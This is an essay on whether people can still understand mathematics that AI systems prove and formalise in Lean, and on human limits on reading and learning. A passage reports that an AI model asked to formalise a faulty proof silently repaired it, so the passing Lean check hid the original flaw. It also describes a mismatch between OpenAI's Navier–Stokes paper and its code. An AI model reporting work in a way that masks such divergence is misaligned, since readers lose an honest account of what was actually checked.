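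Mathematicians have already tried to divide up a proof too large for one person, the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. Every finite group breaks down into finite simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification theorem says that each finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the largest of which has about 8 × 10^53 elements. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, though Scientific American noted in 2015 that some people put it closer to 10,000.

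One person studying full-time at one to eight hours a page would need 10 to 80 years to read 15,000 pages. A hundred people who divided the pages equally would need 150 to 1,200 hours each. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker (2026) treat the classification of finite simple groups as possibly the first example of mathematics on this scale, and study the role of trust and consensus in it.

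Trust also hid a large gap in the proof. Daniel Gorenstein, who coordinated much of the work, said in a 1978 lecture that the proof would need at least 5,000 journal pages and that perhaps 80% of them already existed (Gorenstein (1978), in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*). In 1983 he announced that the proof was complete, but he was wrong about the case of the "quasithin" groups, which nobody had finished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004, with a proof that Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) puts at 1,221 pages. For two decades, most mathematicians could reasonably believe that somebody understood every part of the proof, although nobody understood the quasithin case.

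Meanwhile the people who knew the proof were growing old. Gorenstein died in 1992. By October 2026 Aschbacher was 82 and Ronald Solomon, who had joined the project in 1972, was 77. Sharing each part among several people protects a field less when they are all about the same age. If five experts each have a 30% chance of leaving within ten years, and they leave independently, the chance of losing all five is about 0.2%. The chance is higher if they are close in age, because they are likely to leave at around the same time.

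Mathematicians tried to make the proof easier to pass on. Aschbacher, Smith, Solomon and Richard Lyons wrote a 350-page overview, which a newcomer can use to see how the parts fit together but not to check them. Gorenstein, Lyons and Solomon had also begun a "second-generation" proof, a continuous text that they expected to fill about 5,000 pages. *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015) described the rewriting as still only partly done more than twenty years after the first volume. Ten volumes had come out by 2023.

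On October 26, 2026, the startup Axiom announced that its AI agents had translated the whole first-generation proof into Lean. The work took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of code. Huxiu reports that engineers and mathematicians split the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, which the agents divided further. An agent that needed a step not yet proved could hand it to another agent, and all the results went into one shared repository. This is also a division of labour, but it depends much less on trust. If a Lean project is missing a case like the quasithin groups, the theorem that needs it has no complete proof, and Lean can report the gap.

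The translation exposed errors in the published papers. Axiom counts 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, besides many misprints and dropped conditions. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Axiom found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 papers, so the two counts probably use different criteria.

The most serious error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the odd part of a group G, written O(G), is its largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. A normal subgroup is a smaller group inside G that G's own symmetries leave in place as a whole. An involution is a symmetry, such as a half-turn, that undoes itself when repeated. The elements of G that commute with an involution form a group, which has its own odd part. G is unbalanced if, for some involution, that odd part does not lie inside O(G).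 The theorem classifies the unbalanced groups, and mathematicians need it to show that no finite simple group is missing from the list.

John Walter's 1986 proof assumed that applying a certain operation to any group in a particular family always gives another group in that family. According to Huxiu, the agents found that this assumption fails for a group called PSL₂(49). Axiom consulted Lyons and Solomon, and the mathematicians worked out another route using a theory Solomon had published in 1976. The AI system then proved the new result that this route required. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, an accompanying paper by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes the flaw in Walter's proof and their alternative.

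The theorem is still true, which reflects well on the mathematicians' judgement, but the flaw had stood for 40 years in a part of the proof that other parts relied on. Specialists who use each other's theorems don't necessarily check each other's proofs. The repair is better evidence for shared understanding, because some people still knew the subject well enough to suggest a way around the flaw. If a similar flaw had been found twenty years later, there might have been nobody to ask. The Lean version preserves the argument for as long as people keep the files, but translating the classification into code doesn't give anyone a full understanding of it, and Quanta Magazine describes it as something "no human had fully understood".

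### When there is nobody to ask

When a machine finds a proof by itself, there may never have been a person who could explain it. On the day of Axiom's announcement, OpenAI said that an unreleased model had solved the first part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether equations that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces have a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked whether the Lean version matched the problem and said they were satisfied. But they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page prose proof, which OpenAI had not yet published.

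The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". Evidently, human specialties can also depend on very few people. But Balaban's colleagues could ask him questions, whereas nobody could yet explain the whole machine-made proof. Even the human author of a proof made with AI may be unable to explain it. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge acknowledged that Claude had far surpassed him in the final stages of their six weeks of work.

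Some philosophers think this difference matters little, since scientists have always relied on things they don't understand. Heidari and Mohseni argue that reliability may be enough for knowledge but not for understanding, in reply to the view that people who rely on AI need only evidence that it is reliable. They also consider the objection that science loses understanding all the time. Few physicists can derive the results behind their instruments, for example, and few researchers calculate by hand what their statistical software does for them. Heidari and Mohseni argue that in those cases the understanding usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers and teachers. AI can take over a task without anyone gaining the understanding lost by the people who used to do it, and it can also take over the checking that would let people notice mistakes.

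One could respond that AI systems should count as members of the scientific community. The community would then include a member that understands a proof whenever a system could explain it, criticise it and answer questions about it. Heidari and Mohseni reply that science exists to serve human ends, and that understanding serves those ends only when people have it. They add that current AI systems have no reputation at stake in what they claim, and that a profession cannot sanction them as it can its human members. They don't rule out that communities might one day accept AI systems as members, but they would still want human checks for as long as people could not confirm the systems' reliability and aims independently of AI.

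This reply is convincing if the aim is human understanding, but some people may only want good decisions. For them, the better reason for caution is that AI members would not be independent of each other in the way human specialists usually are. A thousand copies of one model, each covering a different specialty, could all make the same mistake. A company could also withdraw the model, and every specialty would lose its expert at once.

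### How AI advice can erode shared knowledge

Even if people could cover every specialty, they might have less reason to try. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model in which accurate AI advice helps each person today but reduces what the community knows later.

In the model, people need two kinds of knowledge to make good decisions. An investor, for example, needs general knowledge of how markets work and specific knowledge of her own income, plans and tolerance for risk. Each kind makes the other more useful. When she studies, she learns about her own situation and also adds a little to the general knowledge that everyone in her community shares. She ignores this second benefit when she decides how much to study, because it goes mostly to others.

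When AI gives a person advice tailored to her situation, the advice replaces part of what she would have gained from studying, so she studies less. That is sensible for her, but if everybody does it, the community adds less to its general knowledge, which goes out of date and needs continual renewal. As general knowledge declines, studying becomes less useful, and people study even less.

A simpler calculation than the one in the paper shows how this can lead to collapse. Suppose a community has 100 units of general knowledge, loses 10% of its stock each year and adds 10 units, so the stock stays at 100. Suppose people stop studying when the stock falls below 60, because studying is no longer worth the effort. If AI advice halves what they add to 5 units a year, the stock falls towards 50. It drops below 60 in the sixteenth year, people stop studying, and the stock then shrinks towards zero.

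Acemoglu and colleagues find the same kind of tipping point when people readily study less in response to good advice. More accurate AI makes collapse possible from higher starting levels, and above a certain accuracy the community collapses wherever it starts. The advice eventually loses its value too, because people can't use it well without general knowledge. So welfare is highest at an intermediate level of accuracy. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help, which is a reason to have open repositories and good contact between specialists.

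MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes a policy that follows from the model. A government would first suspend tailored AI advice until general knowledge had recovered, then permanently cap the accuracy of that advice. This remedy is drastic because in medicine, for example, it would mean giving some of today's patients worse advice to protect the knowledge available to later ones.

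The model is theoretical, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. Acemoglu and colleagues cite falling activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, as evidence that AI is already weakening shared knowledge. People do seem to use the site less because they ask AI instead, but this doesn't show that programmers as a whole know less. The model also assumes that new general knowledge comes mainly from human study. Acemoglu and colleagues do consider AI systems that generate knowledge themselves, and find that some general knowledge then survives even if people stop studying. The model counts that knowledge as part of the community's stock whether or not anyone understands it, so it may understate the loss of human understanding.

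Collapse also seems less likely among researchers than among investors. The MIT Stone Center notes that where people have to learn, as in professions with mandatory training, AI erodes shared knowledge without eliminating it. A doctoral student has to study her subject however good the AI is. The more realistic danger is that each specialist knows fewer findings because she can ask an AI system about the rest. By the coverage formula, if the average fell from 200 findings to 100, the field would need twice as many specialists to cover the same ground.

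### Interpreters of machine results

One way to counter this loss is to pay people to interpret machine results and explain them to others. These interpreters would supply shared knowledge, which people produce too little of in Acemoglu and colleagues' model because most of the benefit goes to others. Heidari and Mohseni's rule on funding and Tao's call to reward "proof digestion" both support paying for this work.

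Some mathematicians already act as interpreters. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that when Axiom's system proves a result in Lean, human mathematicians write an academic explanation to go with it. Rubinstein's 15-step account of the Riemann proof is another example. A full-time interpreter could also give talks about the result, answer questions and look for specialties where it might be useful, as mathematicians normally do for their own important proofs.

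This saves time overall only if enough people want to understand the result. Suppose an interpreter spends 500 hours on a proof, and her explanation cuts the time each later reader needs from 100 hours to 50. She saves time overall once she has more than ten readers. With 100 readers, she saves them 5,000 hours. In an area with a dozen specialists, she saves them 600, only 100 more than she spent. But even if nobody reads her explanation, she now understands the proof and can answer questions about it.

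The number of interpreters would have to grow with the output. If each family of results took an interpreter 500 hours, the 372 families in OpenAI's October release would occupy 124 interpreters for a year. If output doubled every year, the field would need almost 4,000 interpreters five years later. It could prioritize some results for them to explain, but it might then have no one who understands the rest.

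Interpreters would also need enough skill to notice when an AI system's explanation of its own proof is wrong or leaves out the main idea. Heidari and Mohseni recommend that new researchers practise choosing questions, carrying out methods and interpreting results without AI until they are competent. An interpreter who skipped this stage might only pass on an explanation she couldn't defend. Heidari and Mohseni suggest using examinations, job talks and replies to reviewers, where academics already test each other, to check whether researchers can defend their work without AI.

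## Using checked results that nobody understands

If a field has too few people to explain every important result, it could still use some unexplained results, as long as someone has checked them. Supporters of this approach think reliable checking can replace understanding.

Mathematicians have already gained a lot in this way. They had proved many theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis or a broader version called the generalised Riemann hypothesis. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, a correct proof would confirm these theorems immediately. Nobody had to understand the proof for that to happen. Some theorems are still conditional because the checked proof covers only part of the generalised hypothesis, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains.

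### Precedents in medicine and mathematics

Surgeons began using ether in the 1840s because patients under it plainly felt no pain. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder since the mid-twentieth century because it steadies many patients' moods. If doctors had waited for a full explanation of either, patients would have suffered needlessly for decades.

But doctors understood a good deal about how these treatments could go wrong. An anaesthetist watches the patient's breathing and blood pressure and can change the dose within moments. Lithium's effective dose is close to its toxic dose, so doctors measure its level in the blood. They know that the kidneys retain lithium when the body is short of water or salt, so they warn patients about dehydration. A drug that an AI system discovers might come without such knowledge, so lithium is a weaker precedent than it first appears.

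The best precedent in mathematics is the four-colour theorem, which Appel and Haken proved in 1976. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed that the smallest map needing five colours, if one existed, would have to contain at least one of them. A computer then took more than a thousand hours to show that none of the arrangements can occur in such a map, so no map needs five colours.

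Critics said that Appel and Haken had shown the theorem to be true but had not proved it. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer check had brought a kind of experiment into mathematics. In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner completed a formal proof in a language similar to Lean. Their proof removed most of the remaining doubt about the theorem, but it did not help mathematicians who wanted to know why four colours are enough.

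### Three proofs from autumn 2026

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. The proof concludes that it can, at least when an outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI published it as a paper and as Lean code.

A month later, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the paper and the code contain different arguments. At one point the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The code needs m + 5, so it proves a weaker result. At another point they reach different bounds by different methods. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not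 add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

When an AI system translates a written proof into Lean, it can keep revising the code until Lean accepts it, whether or not the code still follows the original argument. Bastounis and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, while the polynomial equals 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors. Anyone who knew only that the Lean version had passed might think the original proof was sound.

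People who only want to use the theorem can ignore the mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof, but it matters to anyone studying the paper to learn why the theorem holds, because Lean has not checked the paper's argument.

On October 26 OpenAI announced its proof about Yang–Mills theory, which five physicists later accepted without claiming to understand it fully. Mint reports that they declared themselves satisfied on November 10 and published the Lean version, which has about a million lines. The proof leaves open the other half of the prize problem, showing that the theory predicts no massless particles. Edward Witten called the result a "very important milestone" but did not expect it to change how physicists work. Physicists had trusted the theory for decades because its predictions were extremely accurate. That supports the idea that testing predictions can be enough to justify trusting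 a theory, although physicists also understood this one well in other ways.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came without a full written version. Alpöge said that one would run to more than 250,000 pages, and several news outlets repeated the figure. Techno-Science's *Hypothèse de Riemann* (2026) reports that on November 23 he called the figure a joke and apologised. He also admitted that the code contained a lot of superfluous material, so its 17 million lines are a poor measure of how hard the argument is.

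In their joint statement of November 21, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, certified "both the statement and the proof". The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not decided by early December whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era".

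### What people still have to understand

Someone who relies on a formal proof can ignore nearly all of it, but she needs to know that the formal statement matches what people meant, that the checker is sound, and that the author added no extra assumptions.

Formal statements can go wrong in surprising ways. For example, many mathematicians believe that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, but nobody in the twentieth century could prove it. Suppose someone writes in Lean that beyond any number there are two different primes p and q with p − q at most 2. Lean's ordinary subtraction for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on never goes below zero, so it gives 3 − 101 = 0. Any two primes with p smaller than q therefore satisfy the condition. Lean would accept an easy proof of this statement, and a careless reader would think the original problem had been solved. Quanta Magazine describes a real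 case from May 2026, when a paper from Meta claimed that 26 mathematics textbooks had been formalised, but the paper turned out to be full of errors.

People had written a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge announced a proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they added the zeta function and the hypothesis to Mathlib. The people checking Alpöge's proof used two independent tools to confirm that he had proved exactly Mathlib's version. A reader can check Mathlib's zeta function without following its whole construction by looking up two theorems about it. The first is that the function equals 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … whenever the real part of s is above 1, and the second is that it has a derivative everywhere except at s = 1. Only one function has both properties away from that point.

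The checkers also had to rule out faults in the software. They ran several versions of the kernel and used two programs, con-leche and con-ron, that have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they worked on an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. This was a sensible precaution. In a Lean community (2025) discussion, Violeta Hernández recalled that when someone proposed an automatic system for registering Lean proofs, other users immediately found many ways to cheat it.

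Extra assumptions are easier to detect. An author can declare any claim an axiom, even the Riemann hypothesis, and Lean will accept it without proof. An author can also write the placeholder "sorry" where a proof is missing. But Lean can list every axiom and placeholder that a theorem depends on. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that Alpöge's five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk.

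A later result does not yet meet this standard. On November 29, Axiom announced that it had extended Alpöge's method to a wider class of zeta functions. Root.cz reports that the code passes the check but uses three additional axioms, which stand for theorems from the literature. Somebody still has to confirm that the axioms match those theorems.

The part people have to understand is tiny compared with the original Riemann proof. The statement is only a few lines long. A cautious reader might also study 1,000 lines of definitions and a 10,000-line kernel, though both figures are guesses.

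| What she reads | Lines | Compared with the original 17.4 million lines | Compared with the shortened 76,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and definitions | 1,000 | 0.006% | 1.3% |
| Kernel | 10,000 | 0.057% | 13% |
| Both | 11,000 | 0.063% | 14% |

She only has to study the kernel once, because it can check every later proof too. The statement also stays the same length however long the proof is, so longer proofs don't require more human reading.

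Suppose an expert needs 5 hours to check a formal statement and 75 hours to study its proof. For the 372 families in OpenAI's October release, she would need 1,860 hours to check the statements, compared with 27,900 to study the proofs. If output doubled every year and the number of experts grew by 4% a year, checking only the statements would delay the point at which experts fall behind by only about 4.1 years. But nobody has to check a statement until someone wants to use the result. If people use only a small and slowly growing part of what AI systems prove, experts could keep up with the checking indefinitely.

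### What a check leaves open

Outside mathematics, no program can check every case. People usually run a trial or test predictions instead, which covers only some conditions. Suppose 3,000 patients take a new drug and none of them dies from it. If the true risk of death were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no deaths would be only 5%, so the risk is probably lower. But if a million people took the drug, it could still kill several hundred of them. The trial also provides little evidence about people unlike those who took part, such as pregnant women if the researchers excluded them.

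Theorems have the same limitation when people apply them to the world. The Navier–Stokes proof is about equations, and engineers still need experiments to find out how well those equations describe a real fluid.

Checking a result also doesn't show when it will stop applying. Suppose an AI system has predicted a river's floods correctly for 30 years, and then a city builds a dam upstream. A hydrologist who understands the predictions knows right away which ones are no longer reliable, while someone who knows only that they have always been correct may not find out until one fails.

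People who understand a proof can also reuse its ideas. OpenAI's October result on the zeta function came with a long AI-written paper. A few weeks later, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he could summarise the argument in half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. A mathematician who has that half-page is much more likely to be able to apply the idea to another problem than one who knows only that Lean accepted the proof. However, Axiom announced its extension of the Riemann proof nine days after Alpöge released the original. If AI systems can extend results as well as find them, further progress may not require people to understand each result.

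Finally, even with a perfect prediction, people still have to decide whether they want the outcome. A trial might show that a drug adds two years to patients' lives but damages their memory. Each patient would then have to judge whether the extra years are worth the damage. She can decide without knowing how the drug works, provided she knows what it does to people like her.

### Whether control and prediction are enough

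Supporters of relying on checks can accept these limits and still argue that control and prediction are enough for most uses. People can keep testing a drug after it goes on sale and withdraw it if it causes harm. They can also ask an AI system under what conditions a result will fail, and test its answer. In the flood example, a good system would have warned the city about the dam.

Heidari and Mohseni agree with much of this. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly without giving reasons, and write that people should use its answers. They also concede that money spent explaining results that already work cannot be spent finding new ones.

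The two sides disagree about whether people should devote resources to understanding results that AI systems already provide reliably. Heidari and Mohseni think they should, partly because people need a way to detect failures that doesn't depend entirely on the systems they are checking. This reason matters more when failures are slow to appear or hard to undo. An anaesthetist notices trouble within moments and can correct it, so she can manage without a full theory of anaesthesia. If people released a genetic change into wild mosquitoes, they might discover the harm years later and be unable to reverse it. Laboratory tests would reduce the risk but couldn't reproduce every condition in the wild, so the case for understanding the change before releasing it is much stronger.

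Better checks could narrow this disagreement but not end it. Even if AI systems could reliably predict every failure, Heidari and Mohseni would still want people to understand the world well enough to govern it themselves. Someone who values science only for its practical benefits has no reason to give anything up for that understanding, and no trial or formal proof can show which view is right.

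## How fast people can take in and learn

To understand a machine-made proof, and not just use it, people have to read it, remember its main ideas and learn to work with them. Psychologists and neuroscientists have measured how fast people do these things in simpler tasks. Their measurements suggest that reading takes only a small part of the total time, and that how quickly people learn depends heavily on what they already know.

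### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that people act on only about 10 bits of information per second, while their senses take in about a billion. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In the game of Twenty Questions, 20 such answers can single out one thing from about a million (2^20). A player who takes a few seconds to think of something is therefore choosing at 10 bits per second or less.

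Zheng and Meister measure the rate in other tasks by asking how many different things a person could have done that would have changed the outcome. How hard a typist hits the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. An advanced typist types about 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that the average character carries only about 1 bit, so her rate is about 10 bits per second. She slows down sharply if she has to type random characters.

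| Activity | What the person gets right | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits after five minutes of study | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 characters a second, worth about 1 bit each | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | One of about 2^65 arrangements, in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | One of about 2^226 orders, in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
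| Reading English | 28 to 45 characters a second, worth about 1 bit each | 28–45 |

Some of these figures are rough, and Zheng and Meister's figure for Tetris looks too low. The best players place three or four pieces a second, and a T-shaped piece can go in up to 36 places. Zheng and Meister get about 7 bits per second, apparently by multiplying the 36 options by the pace before taking the logarithm. A choice among 36 equally likely options carries about 5.2 bits, so three or four choices a second should give about 16 to 21 bits per second. The correction hardly affects their main point that the senses take in about 100 million times more than people act on. A single cone, one of the light-sensitive cells in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and each eye has about 6 million of them.

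The estimate is a poor measure of how much people understand. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that a short sentence can convey a great deal to someone who already shares the speaker's background. "The Riemann hypothesis is true" has 30 characters, so it carries about 30 bits, but a number theorist learns from it that many theorems she knew to be conditional on it now hold. Dividing the length of a proof by 10 bits per second therefore doesn't give the time it takes to understand the proof.

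### Higher and lower estimates

The main criticism of the estimate is that it leaves out what people do without thinking. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, describe an objection by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who accept the limit for deliberate thought but argue that unconscious control of movement carries far more information. Matt Angle gives an example in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. If 14 groups of joints can each take 10 positions and change 10 times a second, describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second. Meister replies, in Neith's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, that unconscious processing could be faster in principle, but that he has seen no proven case. The dispute matters little for studying mathematics, because it is among the most deliberate kinds of thinking.

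Estimates for speech also differ. Researchers who compared 17 languages estimated that the sounds of speech carry about 39 bits per second. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites an estimate of about 13 bits per second for the words. The lower figure makes sense because a listener who has recognised most of a word can usually guess the rest. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) found an even lower limit, 3 to 4 bits per second, for the mental processes that select what reaches conscious attention.

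### One thing at a time

People also attend to only one demanding task at a time. They can follow only one conversation at a party, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between the senses and behaviour would be much smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts at once, but nobody knows why they can't. Zheng and Meister note that a simulated circuit of 2,000 nerve cells can make simple decisions much as monkeys do, and that the front of the human brain has enough nerve cells for 5,000 fruit flies. They suggest that the limit may exist because brains first evolved to steer an animal towards food, and an animal can only be in one place at a time.

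A mathematician can't study two proofs at once, so how much she can study depends on how many hours she has. A more efficient language might not help her learn much faster. Languages that are spoken faster carry less information per syllable, so they convey about as much per second as slower ones. In *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, Futrell and Hahn (2025) simulated codes in which a listener needs to remember as little as possible to predict what comes next. These codes broke messages into units that resemble words and phrases, so ordinary language may already suit the way people process information.

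### Brain–computer interfaces

Some people hope to get around these limits with brain–computer interfaces, devices that read or stimulate brain activity directly. Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink is meant to give people a high-bandwidth connection to AI, because communicating with their fingers is too slow. Zheng and Meister doubt that the fingers are the problem. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded spend about as long inspecting it beforehand as turning it, which suggests that people perceive no faster than they move. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and that a telephone would work just as well.

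Jiang distinguishes between how much data a device can handle and how much a person can express through it. An implant with more electrodes may guess more accurately which word a person is about to say, but the person still has to choose the word and confirm it. Live in the Future reports that the company Paradromics claims over 200 bits per second for its implant in tests on sheep. That figure measures how much data the device can extract, not how fast a sheep thinks. The same article gives 8 to 10 bits per second for Neuralink's implant in people, about the rate of a good typist. Cheaper devices can be far slower. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports that people achieved less than 0.5 bits per second with the interface and about 5 to 6 with a mouse.

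Angle works for Paradromics and has a commercial reason to defend such devices, but he doesn't claim they would make people think faster. He argues that voice commands and spoken descriptions are poor substitutes for these devices, because many paralysed people want to feel that they are moving a robotic limb themselves, and people who have lost their sight want to see their children's faces again. That is a good reason to build better interfaces, but it doesn't suggest that people would study faster with them.

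An implant that put knowledge into the brain, like the "digital neural transfer" in Chiang's story, would help more. Jiang thinks this is unlikely to work for physical skills, because a pattern of activity copied from a pianist's brain would have to fit the recipient's hands, muscles and habits, and people normally develop that fit through practice. But Jiang leaves open whether an interface could write purely factual knowledge, and whether the brain has a faster internal stream of thought that nobody has measured. So an interface might one day speed up the study of mathematics, but there is no evidence yet that one can.

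### Reading

Adults read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, according to a 2019 meta-analysis by the psychologist Marc Brysbaert, which Xie and Alanwar cite. At that speed, someone who reads for 1,000 hours a year covers about 14.3 million words.

This is more than enough to read everything in OpenAI's October release. If the average manuscript has 25 pages of 400 words, reading one takes 42 minutes and reading all 722 takes about 506 hours, a third of a year's full-time study. By the rough estimate given earlier, studying them would take 18,050 to 144,400 hours. Even at the lower end, reading the words would take less than 3% of the reader's time, though formulas take longer to read than ordinary prose. She would spend the rest checking steps, looking up definitions and working out why the argument goes as it does.

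Speed reading therefore wouldn't help much even if it worked. A reader who could understand everything at 700 words a minute would save about 330 hours on the whole release, less than 2% of the lower estimate. Keith Rayner and other reading researchers concluded in a 2016 review that people are unlikely to double or triple their speed without understanding less, and Zheng and Meister note that people who skim at up to 700 words a minute comprehend less. Rayner and his colleagues thought that people could read faster without losing comprehension mainly by practising and by improving their language skills, such as their vocabulary.

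### Remembering

People keep only part of what they take in. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer used experiments on memory for texts, pictures and other material to estimate that people retain about 2 bits per second of study. After allowing for forgetting, he put an adult's whole memory at around a billion bits, or about 125 megabytes. Zheng and Meister reach a much higher upper limit by imagining someone who memorises 10 bits per second day and night for 100 years. That person would still acquire less than 4 gigabytes.

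Forgetting is fast at first and then slows down. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much time he saved when he learned them again. After a day he saved about a third of the original time, and after a month about a fifth. People forget meaningful material more slowly, but they still have to review it. Suppose a specialist understands 200 findings and needs two hours a year to review each one. That would take 400 of her 1,500 hours of study a year, leaving 1,100 for new material.

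Spacing out the reviews makes better use of those hours. In 2008 Nicholas Cepeda and colleagues taught trivia facts to more than 1,300 people and had them review the facts after different gaps. The best gap was about a day for a test a week later, and about three weeks for a test almost a year later. But if a mathematician spaces her study of a new proof over several weeks, newer results may arrive before she finishes.

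### Differences in learning rates

In *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) found that students differed far more in what they knew at the start than in how fast they improved. They analysed 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 students, from elementary school to college, in 27 educational software datasets covering subjects such as mathematics, science and languages. Recruiting people who seem to learn faster may therefore raise a field's study capacity less than expected.

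They fitted a straight line to each student's progress on a skill:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = starting knowledge + learning rate × earlier attempts

Here p is the probability that the student answers correctly on the first try, and ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), called the log-odds, rises as p rises. The typical learning rate was 0.09 log-odds per attempt. At that rate, a student who starts at 55% needs about 13 attempts to reach 80%, and one who starts at 75% needs about 3.

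Koedinger and colleagues compared students at the 25th and 75th percentiles. When they ranked students by starting knowledge, the lower student needed about 13 attempts to reach 80% and the higher one about 4. When they ranked them by learning rate, the lower student needed 8 attempts and the higher one 7.

The result depends on how learning rate is defined. The blog post *Critique of Paper* observes that most people would say a student who needs 3 attempts learns faster than one who needs 13, although the model gives both the same rate. It also quotes the study's definition, under which practice comes after a text or lecture. So if a quick student learned most of a skill from the lecture, the model would count that as starting knowledge.

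Other researchers have found the same pattern in new data. In *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali found it among more than 15,000 students, though all three work for Carnegie Learning, which makes educational software. *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (2026) reports similarly small differences in learning rate among 7,161 students. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports that the learning rates of chemistry students at two-year colleges hardly depended on their preparation in mathematics, although their starting knowledge did.

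The most serious challenge is a statistical one from *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed 26 of the 27 datasets. Some students had made a handful of attempts at a skill and others several hundred, partly because many programs let students move on once they have mastered it. Learning tends to slow with practice, so a straight line fitted to 200 attempts will look flatter than one fitted to the first ten. When Lee and colleagues used only each student's first ten attempts, the spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118%, while the spread in starting knowledge stayed about the same.

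A proportional increase would widen the gap between slower and faster learners from one attempt to about two, still far less than the nine-attempt gap in starting knowledge. However, Lee and colleagues found increases many times larger in some short practice sequences. It is therefore well established that starting knowledge varies a lot, but not that everyone learns at nearly the same rate.

In the original study, students practised small skills with known answers, and the software told them right away whether they were correct. A mathematician studying a new proof may spend weeks on a step without finding out whether she has understood it. The study doesn't support the broader hope The Hechinger Report took from it, that "anyone can learn anything they want" with good exercises and some effort.

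### How long it takes to become an expert

Mastering a whole subject takes thousands of hours. In 1993 the psychologist Anders Ericsson and two colleagues reported that the best violin students at a Berlin academy had practised for about 10,000 hours on average by the age of 20. This average became a popular rule for how long expertise takes, but individuals vary widely. In a 2007 study of chess players by Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli, those who reached master level had needed about 11,000 hours on average, with a range from about 3,000 to more than 23,000.

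An eightfold difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone learns at nearly the same rate. One possible explanation is that small differences compound, because each thing a player learns makes the next one easier to learn.

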